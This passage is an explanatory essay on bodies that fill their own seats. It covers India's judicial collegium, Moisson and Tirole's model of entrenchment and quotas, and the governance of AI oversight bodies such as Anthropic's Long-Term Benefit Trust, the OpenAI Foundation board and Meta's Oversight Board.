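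Women are much rarer at the higher levels of the judiciary. In Chandra and colleagues' data from 1993 onwards, only 12 of the 242 High Court chief justices were women. About 25% of these women went on to the Supreme Court, compared with 36% of the men, a difference that could be due to chance. The greater obstacle was becoming a chief justice, and the Supreme Court's collegium makes those appointments too. Women also join the High Courts about two years later than men, which puts them at a disadvantage when promotion depends on seniority. In early 2026 the Supreme Court had one woman among its 33 judges. Another, Sunita Agarwal, joined in October (Pratap, 2026, *4 Supreme Court judges hail from Allahabad High Court*).

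The clearest change under the collegium is in the careers judges had before their appointment. Among Supreme Court judges appointed since 1970, the share who had been High Court chief justices rose from 53% before the 1993 ruling to 86% after it. Chandra and colleagues found that the rise remained after they allowed for long-term trends. Tripathy found that judges who had started in the lower courts made up 11% of all Supreme Court appointees since 1950 but only 5% of those chosen by the collegium. Nearly nine in ten members of the collegium had gone straight from private practice to a High Court, so they were mostly promoting people with careers like their own.

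Judges may prefer candidates with careers like their own. Another possible reason for the narrowing of careers is the seniority rule, since lower-court judges tend to reach the High Courts late and have little time to rise. But judges wrote that rule, and it also favors people who followed the same path they did. Self-selection therefore explains the narrowing of careers better than it explains the caste imbalance, most of which probably arises before anyone reaches the collegium.

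Tripathy's records also allow a rough check on whether members favour their own caste group. Collegiums that included someone from the Scheduled Castes or Other Backward Classes made 75 of the 144 Supreme Court appointments between 1993 and 2021. Six of those 75 appointees (8%) came from these groups, compared with 3 of the other 69 (4%). Homophily would predict a difference in this direction, but this one could easily be chance. K. G. Balakrishnan, the first Dalit Chief Justice, took part in 29 appointments, more than any other member, and none went to a Dalit. Collegiums promoted so few Dalits overall that this is weak evidence about his preferences.

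### Did publication change later choices?

The Scheduled Castes' share of the collegium's approvals rose from 3.6% in the data Khanna published to 10.8% under Gavai, a difference that is unlikely to be chance alone. The collegium may have been responding to the publication of the data, but Gavai, a Dalit, became Chief Justice nine days later, so the effects of the two events cannot be separated.

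The government's running totals cover a longer period. The Wire reported the total for July 2023, and the Ministry of Law and Justice's *Social Diversity in Higher Judiciary* (2025) gives the total for March 2025, two months before the Court published its data. Subtracting each total from the next gives the number of appointments made in between.

| High Court judges appointed | Number | Scheduled Castes | Scheduled Tribes | Other Backward Classes | All three groups |
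|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 to July 2023 | 604 | 18 | 9 | 72 | 16% |
| July 2023 to March 2025 | 111 | 4 | 7 | 17 | 25% |
| March 2025 to March 2026 | 134 | 11 | 1 | 15 | 20% |

Appointments from the Scheduled Castes rose in the last period, but those from the Scheduled Tribes almost stopped, and the three groups' combined share fell. The biggest improvement came before publication. The numbers are small, and some judges appointed in the last period had won approval before May 2025, so the data cannot rule out a modest effect from publication. The share of approved candidates with a judge in the family fell only slightly, from 6.3% in Khanna's data to 5.4% under Gavai.

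A large effect from publishing candidates' backgrounds would have been surprising. The collegium already had this information on the forms, so publication could work only through public pressure. The public has little power over the senior judges, because they do not face election and seniority decides who joins them.

As the Court published more about the judges it chose, it gave less explanation for choosing them. In 2017 the collegium began publishing its resolutions online with reasons. JURIST's *India dispatch* (2022) reports that brief statements later replaced them. Under Chief Justice D. Y. Chandrachud the resolutions often ran to four pages again, but they shrank to one page under Khanna and a single paragraph under Gavai. Each Chief Justice can decide how much to reveal, and a rule imposed from outside the Court would be harder to abandon.

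The published data also leave out unsuccessful candidates. By May 2025 the High Courts had recommended 406 candidates, and the Supreme Court's collegium had approved 221. The backgrounds of the other 185 would show whether the collegium made the pool less diverse or the High Courts' recommendations already lacked diversity. The Centre for Law & Policy Research also recommends open applications, which could reach lawyers whom no senior judge knows. It reports that a similar change in how courts award the title of senior advocate increased the number of women who received it.

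Publication has at least given critics better evidence. In his letter, Gavai used the government's figures to accuse the collegium of "appeasing and rewarding a single community" (quoted in Roy, *Community with 5% population has 40% representation in Supreme Court*). He acknowledged taking part in some of the decisions he was questioning, but said that propriety prevented him from explaining them.

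## A mathematical model of a body that elects its own members

Records of appointments, such as those of India's collegium, rarely show whether selectors turned down better candidates. Moisson and Tirole instead assume that members want able colleagues and colleagues like themselves, and work out whom such members would elect if they thought ahead to later elections. Their main result is that a majority picks the better candidate except, under some conditions, when doing so could make it lose control.

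### How the model works

The body has an even number of members, *N* = 2*k*, and every member belongs permanently to one of two sides. The sides might differ in politics, sex, religion or scientific approach. In each period one randomly chosen member leaves, and the other 2*k* − 1 elect a replacement by majority vote. Since 2*k* − 1 is odd, one side always has a majority. The majority is tight when it has *k* votes, one more than the other side.

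Each side has one candidate for the vacancy, who is either talented or not. The majority's candidate is better with probability *x*, the minority's candidate (the outsider) is better with the same probability, and the two are equally good with probability 1 − 2*x*. Members know how talented both candidates are and which side each would vote with.

Every member gains *s* from a talented new colleague on either side and *b* from a new colleague on their own side, counted over the time they expect to serve together. Moisson and Tirole assume that *s* is greater than *b*. Otherwise, the majority would elect its own candidate every time.

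If there were only one election, a majority would therefore elect an outsider who was better than its own candidate. But the winner will vote in later elections. A majority with a vote to spare can admit an outsider, lose one of its own members, and still control the next election, so it has no reason to reject a better outsider. A tight majority, which has no vote to spare, is left with exactly half the seats if it admits an outsider, and loses control if the next person to leave is one of its own. Two strategies are therefore worth considering. A merit-based majority always elects the better candidate, while an entrenched majority does so unless it is tight. Both favour their own side when the candidates are equally good.

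### A body of four

In a body of four, three members vote at each election, so a tight majority is two against one. Let *x*, the chance that the outsider is better, be 0.2. Moisson and Tirole's *Online Appendix for "Meritocracy and Homophily in Collegial Organizations"* gives the equations for this case, which have a simple solution.

Suppose a tight majority faces a better outsider. Electing her brings a gain of *s* − *b* but splits the body two against two. A majority member who stays then loses one of his three colleagues at random. There is a one-in-three chance that he loses his only ally, which leaves his side with one vote. If he had elected his own side's candidate, the body would be three against one, with a one-in-three chance that the lone opponent leaves and his side holds all three votes. Otherwise, his side has two votes under either choice. Electing the outsider therefore replaces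 a one-in-three chance of having three votes with a one-in-three chance of having only one.

If both sides choose on merit, a change of control does not affect the talent of later recruits, only which side they come from. The side in control gets the new member in 80% of elections and the other side in 20%, so control is worth 0.6*b* per election. A side with three votes is certain to control the next election and a side with one vote is certain not to, but this gap in their chances shrinks by about 13% with each later election. Adding up the future benefits gives the condition for merit-based choice:

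*s*/*b* ≥ 1 + *δ*(1 − 2*x*) / [3 − (3 − 2*x*)*δ*]

Here *δ* is the weight a member gives to a benefit at the next election compared with the same benefit now. It equals the ordinary time discount factor multiplied by ¾, the chance of still being a member.

| Time discount factor | Merit-based choice can last if *s*/*b* is at least | Entrenchment can last if *s*/*b* is at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.11 | 1.21 |
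| 0.96 | 1.38 | 2.00 |

Impatient members will choose on merit if they value talent 11% more than likeness, but patient members will do so only if they value it 38% more. Choosing a less talented candidate loses talent once, but control benefits members in every later election, and patient members give those elections more weight. Longer terms of office should have the same effect as patience.

The two ranges overlap because each side is more willing to risk losing control if it expects the other to choose on merit too. Where both outcomes are possible, Moisson and Tirole prove that all current members would be better off choosing on merit, and so assume that they do. This assumption is optimistic, because two sides that distrust each other could stay entrenched. If members are patient, this could happen even when talent is worth nearly twice as much as likeness.

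### Why likeness is a poor sign of entrenchment

The next table compares the body of four with a neutral body over a long run of elections. The neutral body also elects the better candidate, but tosses a coin when the two are equally good.

| Share of elections in which | Neutral | Merit-based | Entrenched |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three voters are on the same side | 25% | 57% | 62.5% |
| The majority's candidate wins | 50% | 80% | 87.5% |
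| The better candidate loses | 0% | 0% | 7.5% |
| Control then passes to the other side | 19% | 4% | 0% |

Most of the uniformity comes from how the majority settles ties. A merit-based body is far more uniform than a neutral one even though it never turns away a better candidate, and entrenchment adds only about five percentage points. A uniform membership might therefore be evidence that members prefer people like themselves, but it is almost no evidence of whether they choose weaker candidates for that reason.

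Changes of control are more informative. An entrenched majority never loses control in this model, so a single change rules out entrenchment. The absence of a change is weaker evidence, because a merit-based body of four has about a 16% chance of going 50 elections without one. It would take about 80 elections for that chance to fall to 5%, which means about 80 years of records if one member left each year.

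### When a majority wants more than one spare vote

In the basic model, a candidate is either talented or not. When Moisson and Tirole let talent vary by degrees, every majority holds outsiders to a higher standard, because its own candidate both resembles its members and strengthens its control of the body. The extra talent required of an outsider is always greater than *b*, and it rises as the majority shrinks. This trend can reverse if, for example, a side with two-thirds of the seats can change the body's rules.

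Control can also be uncertain. Suppose nine members are due to vote, each independently has a 10% chance of being absent, and a coin settles ties. A majority of five against four would lose about 17% of the votes on which the two sides disagreed, while a majority of six against three would lose about 0.6%. An extra seat makes such a majority much safer, so it may reject better outsiders even when it is not tight. Moisson and Tirole call this super-entrenchment. They show that if *s* is only slightly greater than *b*, independent absences lead the majority to reject better outsiders at every size. Doubt about how recruits will vote has a similar effect. Better attendance and stricter party discipline can therefore make elections fairer to outsiders, because a majority that is sure of its votes does not need extra seats.

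If one side cares more about likeness or is more patient than the other, that side decides the outcome. If it would entrench itself once it gained control, the other side must either entrench itself first or choose members on merit and eventually lose control for good.

Rejected candidates can often stand again, as they do in science academies. A group with a narrow majority therefore loses less by rejecting an excellent outsider, because it can admit her later, when her vote would no longer threaten that majority. Checking only whether the best people eventually got in would miss this delay.

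Moisson and Tirole model a body with junior and senior ranks where only seniors vote. They find that seniors hire juniors purely on merit but promote talented members of their own side more often. Hiring juniors carries no risk because juniors have no vote. The difference in careers between India's High Courts and its Supreme Court fits this general pattern, though it could have other causes.

### Judging outsiders less accurately

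So far, members have judged both candidates equally well. Suppose instead that they can assess only their own side's candidate, as econometricians might when comparing one of their own with a development economist. They will elect their own candidate if he is talented. If he is not, they must guess at the outsider, whose expected value is

*s*† = *s* × *x* / (probability that the majority's own candidate is not talented)

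If *s*† is no more than *b*, the majority never admits an outsider and the body becomes completely uniform. When *x* is 0.2 and half of all candidates are talented, *s*† is 0.4*s*. A body in which talent was worth twice as much as likeness would then admit no outsiders, although with good information it could have chosen on merit even at the higher level of patience in the table.

This version still requires members to have some preference for their own side. If *b* were zero, they would take a chance on the outsider whenever their own candidate was poor. The model in *Culture, Information, and Screening Discrimination* (Cornell and Welch, 1996) requires no such preference, because its employers pick the single best prospect from a large field.

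In the numerical example near the start, the estimates had a spread of 0.9 for similar candidates and 0.5 for the others. A selector therefore gives a weight of 0.81 to what she sees of a similar candidate but only 0.25 to what she sees of another, and relies on the average for the rest. If two candidates both seem 2 points above average, she will rate the similar one 1.62 points above average and the other 0.5 points above.

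With one candidate from each background, the two are equally likely to come top. With ten from each, one of the similar candidates comes top about 85% of the time. Cornell and Welch therefore expect the effect to be more common where there are many applicants and interviews are cheap. They also expect it where applicants must acquire skills specific to the job.

Benson, Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn (2023), in *Discrimination in Hiring*, looked for this effect among 48,755 new salespeople at a large American retailer. Managers were more likely than others in the same store to hire people of their own race. If they judged their own group more accurately, they would have made fewer mistakes, and those recruits' sales should have varied less. If they preferred their own group and held it to a lower standard, its sales should have varied more. Among black and Hispanic managers and recruits, the variance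 was 18% lower when manager and recruit were of the same race, which suggests that managers judged their own group more accurately. For white and black pairs, the possible causes seemed to offset one another. The recruits were subordinates who would never vote on later hires, so the study separates judgement and taste from concern about control.

The effect of a racial quota depends on why managers favor their own race. Benson and colleagues point out that a quota should raise productivity if managers simply prefer their own race, because they have been rejecting better candidates, but lower it if managers cannot tell which candidates of other races are good.

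### Quotas and blind selection

Moisson and Tirole use the model to compare ways an outside authority could address entrenchment. A quota that guarantees the minority some seats means the majority must sometimes pass over a better candidate of its own. But control is also less valuable to a majority that cannot fill every seat as it likes, so a slim majority has less reason to hold on to it.

Either effect can dominate, as the body of four illustrates. If talent is worth 1.3 times as much as likeness and the time discount factor is 0.96, the body is entrenched without a quota, and the better candidate loses in 7.5% of elections. Reserving one of the four seats for whichever side is in the minority can then have two outcomes. If tight majorities respond by choosing on merit, the better candidate loses in only 4.2% of elections, all of them cases where the quota bars the majority's own candidate.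 If the two sides continue to distrust each other and stay entrenched, the figure rises to 20%, because the quota keeps majorities tight and only tight majorities discriminate. Moisson and Tirole likewise conclude that, in bodies of any size, a quota too small to change the majority's behaviour lowers the quality of recruits.

Blind selection prevents voters from discriminating by hiding which side a candidate belongs to, but it also hides whatever they would have learned by meeting the candidates. It improves recruitment only if the majority would otherwise be entrenched and the anonymous evidence is good. Orchestras can audition a violinist behind a screen, but it is hard to see how judges could assess a colleague's record without knowing whose it was.

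A common compromise is to draw up the shortlist blind and then interview. In Moisson and Tirole's model, this can backfire because a blind shortlist may contain only outsiders, which would force a narrow majority to give up a seat. If members value talent only slightly more than similarity to themselves, the majority protects its control by rejecting better outsiders whenever it has the choice. Moisson and Tirole cite a 2015 trial in which anonymous résumés increased discrimination. But the applicants in that trial wanted ordinary jobs and would have had no say in later hiring, so fear of losing control probably doesn't explain the result.

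### Overruling the majority or rewarding quality

An overseer who sometimes discovers that the majority has rejected a better candidate could reverse the decision. But the possibility of reversal also makes the majority's control uncertain, so the majority may discriminate earlier, before it is under threat, to build up a safety margin.

How serious this is depends heavily on how much members value talent. In the body of four, suppose the overseer catches half of all such rejections and the time discount factor is again 0.96. If *s*/*b* is below about 1.05, the majority turns away better outsiders even when all three voters are on its side. Although the overseer corrects half of these decisions, the better candidate loses in 10% of elections, compared with 7.5% if nobody intervened. If *s*/*b* is between 1.05 and 1.38, the majority discriminates only when it is narrow, and the overseer cuts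 the figure to 4%. In a body this small, overruling does harm only when members barely prefer talent to likeness. The range could be different in a larger body, where a majority can build a larger margin.

Moisson and Tirole cite a study by Moreira and Pérez as evidence of safety margins. It examines the Pendleton Act of 1883, which made applicants for some posts in the largest American customs districts sit examinations. The people hired for those posts had better professional backgrounds, but discriminatory hiring increased in exempt posts. This fits the idea that selectors shift favouritism to wherever they still have discretion. The case matches the model only loosely, because customs employees did not elect their colleagues.

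Moisson and Tirole favour rewards for quality. An authority could pay the body a bonus for each talented member, fine members who vote down a better candidate, or publicise such votes so that those responsible lose standing. These measures make merit more attractive without making control less secure, so the majority has no reason to build a margin. A small reward is enough if the body is close to the threshold. At a ratio of 1.3, patient members of the body of four would switch to merit if a bonus raised the value of talent by a little over 6%.

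This recommendation works only if an outsider can measure talent. Research assessments try to do this for universities, with the known weaknesses of citation counts. If a government paid a constitutional court bonuses for electing good judges, it would gain the influence that self-election is meant to prevent. Quotas require less information, because an authority only has to know which side each member belongs to, but that can also be hard to establish when the sides differ in outlook rather than sex or caste.

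### When talented candidates can refuse

Candidates in this model always accept a seat. Moisson and Tirole (2026), in *Managing Diversity to Attract Talent*, let them decline. Talented people have good alternatives, and talented outsiders will not join a body where they would have few colleagues of their own kind. The majority may then choose ordinary outsiders over equally ordinary candidates of its own kind, purely to attract talented outsiders. Moisson and Tirole (2019), in *Cooptation*, included this idea in an early version of the model.

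The simplest version fills every seat at once. If *S* is the talented share of members and *M* the majority's share, a majority member receives *Ss* + *Mb* and a minority member *Ss* + (1 − *M*)*b*. Let *b* be 1 and *s* be 1.5, and suppose each side has enough talented candidates to fill 20% of the seats. If the majority admits only the talented minority candidates, they would each receive 0.8, so they refuse to join if they can get 0.85 elsewhere. Adding ordinary minority candidates until the minority reaches 25% raises this to 0.85, and the talented ones accept. Majority members then receive 1.35 each, against 1.30 in a body made up entirely of their own side. If talented candidates could get 0.95 elsewhere, the minority would have to reach 35%. Majority members would then receive only 1.25, so they would do better to admit only their own side.

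When members are replaced gradually, small differences at the start can have lasting effects. A body that is already fairly able and mixed may keep recruiting outsiders until the talented ones want to join. A slightly weaker or more uniform body stops recruiting outsiders, becomes completely uniform, and ends with half the share of talented members. A quota can move a body from the second path to the first if it is already close to the threshold between them. But if a body is so weak that even the majority's own talented candidates are reluctant to join, a quota can make things worse because it removes the only thing that attracted them, the prospect of working with members of their own group.

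Patience has the opposite effect in this second model, because patient members will accept less congenial colleagues now to get abler ones later. The two results are compatible because the majority in this model never risks losing control. Which model suits a given body depends on whether its members have more reason to fear losing control or failing to attract recruits. University departments compete for recruits and are often turned down, but few scientists refuse election to a national academy, so the first model probably describes academies better.

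### Do the assumptions hold?

In the model, the two sides are fixed and known in advance, which suits a council split between Tories and Whigs better than most elite bodies. Members of a court differ in caste, region, career and legal philosophy, and a majority on one of these may be a minority on another. Moisson and Tirole have studied a version with three groups, in which a moderate group can stay in control without a majority by allying with the smaller of the two extremes. People also change after they join, and if recruits come to think like their colleagues, admitting an outsider is less risky than it is in the model. China's Politburo seems to have penalised candidates from members' own home towns, so *b* may sometimes be negative.

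The model also assumes that everyone agrees on who is talented. Rivera's interviewers disagreed, with those who had high grades valuing grades and former athletes valuing sport. If each side defines talent by its own strengths, a majority can reject the other side's best candidates while sincerely believing that it chooses on merit. Fines and publicity would then have little moral force, and members would dispute any outside measure of talent. The records would also make it hard to tell this disagreement from entrenchment, except that the effects of disagreement should not depend on how thin the majority is.

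The assumption that departures are random is the easiest to replace. Indian judges retire at a known age, so their colleagues can work out years ahead who will leave next. A narrow majority can safely admit an outsider now if the next member to leave is an opponent. If the next to leave is one of its own, it will certainly lose control by admitting an outsider, whereas in the body of four the risk was one in three. Discrimination should therefore cluster just before members of the majority retire, and researchers could look for this pattern in appointment dates. Members who can choose when to retire may also time their departure to help their side.

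The existing evidence does not directly test the model's main predictions. Moisson and Tirole cite studies in which voters support more exclusionary measures as a local minority grows. They also cite the Italian promotion panels where men became less favourable to women once a woman joined, although those panels did not elect their own successors. They leave it to future research to establish whether longer tenure leads to entrenchment.

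Leicester's old corporation is hard to explain with the basic model. It had 72 members and was solidly Tory, so it could have admitted several able Dissenters without endangering its majority. If its members had valued talent more than likeness, been sure of their votes and judged Dissenters accurately, they should have done so. They apparently did not, which suggests that at least one of those conditions failed. Most likely they did not value talent more than likeness, since a partisan council that spent heavily on elections may have had little use for able opponents.

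## AI oversight bodies that fill their own seats

An AI oversight body is a group of people with authority over a powerful AI system or the company that develops it. The best documented example is the Long-Term Benefit Trust at Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. The trust has five seats, and its trustees elect most of the company's directors and choose their own successors. The board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the maker of ChatGPT, also fills its own seats. Meta's Oversight Board is a looser comparison. Its members help choose new members, but it rules on disputed social media posts, not on how Meta develops AI.

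### What Anthropic's trustees control

When Anthropic announced the Trust in 2023, it argued that election by shareholders pushes directors to put shareholders' financial interests first. Customers and workers can negotiate terms with a company, but members of the public harmed by its technology have no contract with it. Anthropic expected AI to have unusually large effects of this kind, so it wanted most of its directors to also answer to people with no financial stake.

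Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds Class T shares, which bring in no money but let the trustees elect and remove some of the directors. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), outside lawyers who helped to design the Trust, explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the trustees would start with one of five board seats and gain others as time passed or the company raised more money. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October 2026 before the company sold shares to the public, the trustees now elect a majority of the authorised board. Popular AI (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. They therefore influence the company mainly through the directors they choose and the advice they give.

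In early October, four of the seven seats on Anthropic's board belonged to the Trust, but one of the four had been vacant since May, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong (loops, 2026). The other three directors were the chief executive, Dario Amodei; his sister Daniela Amodei, the company's president; and a representative of investors. The board could therefore split three to three, and the chief executive broke ties, so the Trust's directors could not outvote the rest until the trustees filled the fourth seat.

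Anthropic's seven co-founders control most of the matters that the trustees don't. A company the founders own holds a single share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the directors the trustees don't choose. The Trust's share has no end date, but *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains that the founders' share lapses once that company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days.

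### How trustees choose trustees

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search, and sitting trustees have elected new ones since then. According to Morley and colleagues, the trustees must consult the company's directors and chief executive about each appointment and consider their views, but do not need their agreement. This consultation is partly circular, because the trustees elect most of the directors.

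Candidates for the Trust also seem to talk with Anthropic's executives. In a statement Anthropic published when he joined, Richard Fontaine referred to his conversations with Dario and Daniela Amodei. A candidate has good reason to meet the people he would oversee. But such meetings also let executives judge whether they would get on with him, which is how interviewers at the elite firms Rivera studied often judged fit.

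Trustees serve one-year terms, so their colleagues regularly reconsider them. Several have served for more than two years, so terms are evidently renewable. The Trust's members therefore decide who is reappointed as well as who fills vacancies. Indian judges, by contrast, do not need their colleagues' approval to stay in office. One-year terms make it equally easy to drop a trustee who does the job badly and one who keeps disagreeing with the others.

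Trustees may not own shares in Anthropic, but this rule does not stop them from later taking a job there. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, became a trustee in January 2026 and left in August to become the company's first chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Nothing suggests that the prospect of a job affected his decisions as a trustee. Still, a trustee who hopes to work for a company has a reason to please its executives, even if he owns no shares.

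### Who can change the Trust

Under the rules that Morley and colleagues described in 2023, the trustees could change the Trust with the shareholders' agreement. They could also do so with the directors' agreement, until the trustees gained the power to elect a majority of the board. A large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the Trust without the trustees' consent, and the required supermajority would grow as the trustees gained power. Anthropic defended this "failsafe" by saying that the Trust was an experiment and that designers rarely get such a thing right the first time.

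The 2026 filing appears to have moved this power towards the people the trustees oversee. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading by a writer who follows the industry, concludes that the founders can overrule the Trust, but only if the employees join them. Employees other than the founders receive a class of shares that carries votes on a few matters. Employees who cared about the company's mission might well refuse to help the founders weaken the Trust. They would be a poorer safeguard if the trustees wanted something that would cost founders and employees a lot of money, such as a long delay in releasing a model.

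KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* points out that the Trust's control of the board also makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, so it does not need an independent nominating committee. Anthropic has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating committee. An arrangement meant to make the board more independent of shareholders has thus allowed an executive to have a formal role in nominations, which most listed companies would have to forbid.

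### The trustees so far

Nine people had served on the Trust by the end of October 2026. The last column of the table lists the trustees in office just before each later appointment.

| Trustee | Period | Position on joining | Already serving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jason Matheny | 2023 to December 2023 | Head of RAND, a policy research organisation | Chosen by Anthropic's board |
| Paul Christiano | 2023 to April 2024 | Founder of the Alignment Research Center, which works on AI safety | Chosen by Anthropic's board |
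| Kanika Bahl | 2023 to January 2026 | Head of Evidence Action, a global health charity | Chosen by Anthropic's board |
| Zach Robinson | 2023 to January 2026 | Interim head of Effective Ventures US, an effective altruism organisation | Chosen by Anthropic's board |
| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | Since 2023 | Head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative | Chosen by Anthropic's board |
| Richard Fontaine | Since June 2025 | Head of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank | Bahl, Robinson, Shah |
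| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | January to August 2026 | Head of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace | Bahl, Fontaine, Robinson, Shah |
| Ben Bernanke | Since July 2026 | Economist and former head of the Federal Reserve | Cuéllar, Fontaine, Shah |
| Christopher Stubbs | Since October 2026 | Harvard astrophysicist | Bernanke, Fontaine, Shah |

Matheny left to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work, and Christiano left to lead AI safety at a new American government institute. The trustees added nobody until June 2025, so only three of the five seats were filled for more than a year. India's collegium also left seats empty when its members could not agree, and in both cases nobody else could fill them. With only three trustees, each vote also counted for more, and two people could have chosen the next trustee if a simple majority is enough.

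Four of the five founding trustees came from global health, AI safety research or effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. The four people the trustees later chose themselves all came from other fields: national security, law and foreign policy, economics, and physics. A random split of the nine trustees into groups of five and four would put all four people from the first set of fields in the group of five only about 4% of the time.

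That figure makes the change look more certain than it is, because the fields were grouped after the appointments were made, and a different grouping would give a different answer. Matheny had held senior national security posts in the American government before he ran RAND, so the Trust had a trustee with that background from the start. Fontaine could be seen as his replacement.

Even if the shift is real, the trustees may not have caused it alone, because the company was also changing. Anthropic announced models for American national security agencies in the same week as Fontaine's appointment. Shah cited AI's growing role in competition between states as a reason for appointing Cuéllar (Anthropic, 2026). Bernanke joined a month after the company filed confidentially to go public, when a famous central banker would have reassured investors. Trustees looking for skills they lacked would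 have chosen much the same people as a company looking for influence in Washington.

The appointments are some evidence against the simplest form of homosocial reproduction, since the trustees did not choose people from their own professions. Anthropic (2026) said when it announced Bernanke's appointment that it was looking for expertise in a wide range of areas. The trustees have also elected directors whose backgrounds differ from their own, including Reed Hastings, who co-founded Netflix, and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis. Most of the trustees have led charities or research organisations. However, a board needs people with business experience, so these choices may reflect the job more than the trustees' tastes.

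Similarity in other respects is harder to rule out. All four people chosen by the trustees are men, and the Trust has had no women since Bahl left. Choosing four men would happen by chance about 6% of the time if women made up half of the suitable candidates, and about 24% of the time if they made up 30%. All four men have also worked for or advised the American government. The trustees may see that experience as a requirement of the job, or it may reflect where they look for candidates.

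Shared networks may also connect people from different professions. Christiano co-wrote a well-known paper on AI safety with Dario Amodei years before becoming a trustee. Shah was once a managing director of GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors and has supported Evidence Action, the charity that Bahl ran. Open Philanthropy, a large funder with roots in effective altruism, has paid for AI research at Fontaine's think tank and at organisations that Matheny and Christiano led. Fontaine therefore seems to differ from the founding trustees more in profession than in funding ties. These connections do not show that a tie decided any appointment, because people who have worked on AI policy for years are likely to share funders and colleagues, and nobody outside the process knows whom the trustees considered and rejected.

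### The case for letting trustees choose

Morley and colleagues compare the Trust to a nonprofit hospital, whose directors commonly appoint their successors. They say its rules balance the trustees' independence with a close working relationship with the company. Choosing their own successors protects the trustees from investors and executives who might prefer a more compliant group. The duty to consult and the yearly terms are supposed to keep the trustees accountable despite their independence.

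This is a good argument against letting shareholders choose the trustees, because the Trust exists to resist them when their interests conflict with the public's. It is a weaker argument for letting the trustees choose, because universities, scientific academies or a court could each nominate a trustee without giving shareholders a say. Such nominators might know little about AI or bring politics into the Trust, but the comparison with hospitals does not address the option of using them. The Indian judges' case for the collegium had a similar gap.

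The comparison with hospitals is also incomplete because regulators inspect hospitals, and a badly run one loses patients and staff. Anthropic's founders wanted the Trust because laws and norms had not yet caught up with AI. Morley and colleagues explain that the company and large, long-standing groups of shareholders may go to court to enforce the Trust, but they name nobody who could do so on behalf of the public, whose interests the trustees are supposed to protect.

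### What critics object to

Some critics doubt that it matters much who the trustees are. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay written while the trustees were still gaining board seats, argues that shareholders could apparently overrule or abolish the Trust, and that Anthropic had not shown that trustees could do anything shareholders disliked. The trustees have since gained the right to elect most of the board, which weakens this objection. But Anthropic has published no case of the trustees using their power against its executives' wishes. That could mean the trustees are weak, that they are too close to the executives, or that the two sides have agreed.

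Others object to secrecy. Loops complained that neither the agreement that governs the Trust nor a voting agreement it had joined was public. The voting agreement might restrict which directors the trustees can elect. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, also called the Trust opaque just before the filing. The filing then disclosed much more about how the Trust fits into the company, but Anthropic normally reveals only the result of the trustees' deliberations about candidates, with a biography and some words of welcome.

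Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a body for good corporate governance but not for AI safety. The membership partly supports this view. Anthropic's filing lists AI safety first among the trustees' areas of expertise, but no trustee since Christiano has come from a career in technical safety research. However, the trustees' main task is to choose directors, which someone experienced in judging institutions may do better than a machine learning researcher. They can also ask the company for information and resources. But trustees who need experts to tell them whether a model is dangerous will depend heavily on which experts they ask, and many of the best informed work for Anthropic.

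### The OpenAI Foundation's board

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, with Sam Altman and Elon Musk as the first co-chairs of its board. A nonprofit of this kind has no shareholders, so its directors elect new directors. OpenAI's founders wanted an organisation that did not have to make money for investors, and a self-electing board was a common way to run one. The board kept control after OpenAI set up a for-profit company in 2019.

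On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. He returned four days later, after employees revolted and investors applied heavy pressure (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). Of the four directors who had removed him, only Adam D'Angelo stayed. He formed a temporary board with two newcomers, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, and in March 2024 that board added more directors and gave Altman back his board seat.

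Directors formally chose directors throughout, but people with no vote had forced most of a self-electing board to replace itself. Someone reading only the written rules would see nothing unusual. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* concludes from this that power inside an AI company may not match what is on paper. Employees and investors could do the same to Anthropic's trustees by threatening to leave, whatever the rules on amendment.

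OpenAI reorganised in October 2025. Its nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, with the right to appoint and remove every director of the company. That is more power than Anthropic's trustees have, but the Foundation was much less separate from the company it oversaw. Altman, the company's chief executive, sat on the Foundation's board and so helped choose his own overseers, whereas Anthropic's trustees only have to consult the company when they choose new trustees. At the time of the reorganisation, almost all the other Foundation directors also sat on the company's board. The main exception was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chaired the safety committee.

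The attorneys general of Delaware and California supervise charities, which gives OpenAI an outside check that Anthropic's Trust seems to lack. Both attached conditions to OpenAI's reorganisation, but neither chooses its directors. OpenAI publishes the biographies of the directors it appoints but not the names of other candidates.

Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who left OpenAI's board in 2023, argued in The Economist the following year that AI companies cannot be relied on to govern themselves under pressure to make a profit. Losing a fight with the company may have biased them, but they had also tried to use powers that other oversight groups have only on paper. They called for government regulation rather than a different way of choosing directors.

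### Meta's Oversight Board

Facebook, now Meta, set up the Oversight Board to make final decisions about whether particular posts stay online. The company chose four co-chairs, worked with them to select 16 more members, and announced these first 20 in May 2020. Under the Board's charter, a committee of its members selects later candidates. Meta and the public may suggest names, and a separate group of trustees formally appoints the new members. Members can serve up to three terms of three years each.

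Meta funds a trust that pays the Board's members, so that the company cannot stop a member's salary to punish her for an unwelcome ruling. The trust's trustees can remove a member for breaking the code of conduct but not for how she decides a case. Anthropic's trustees have no comparable published protection when their yearly terms end.

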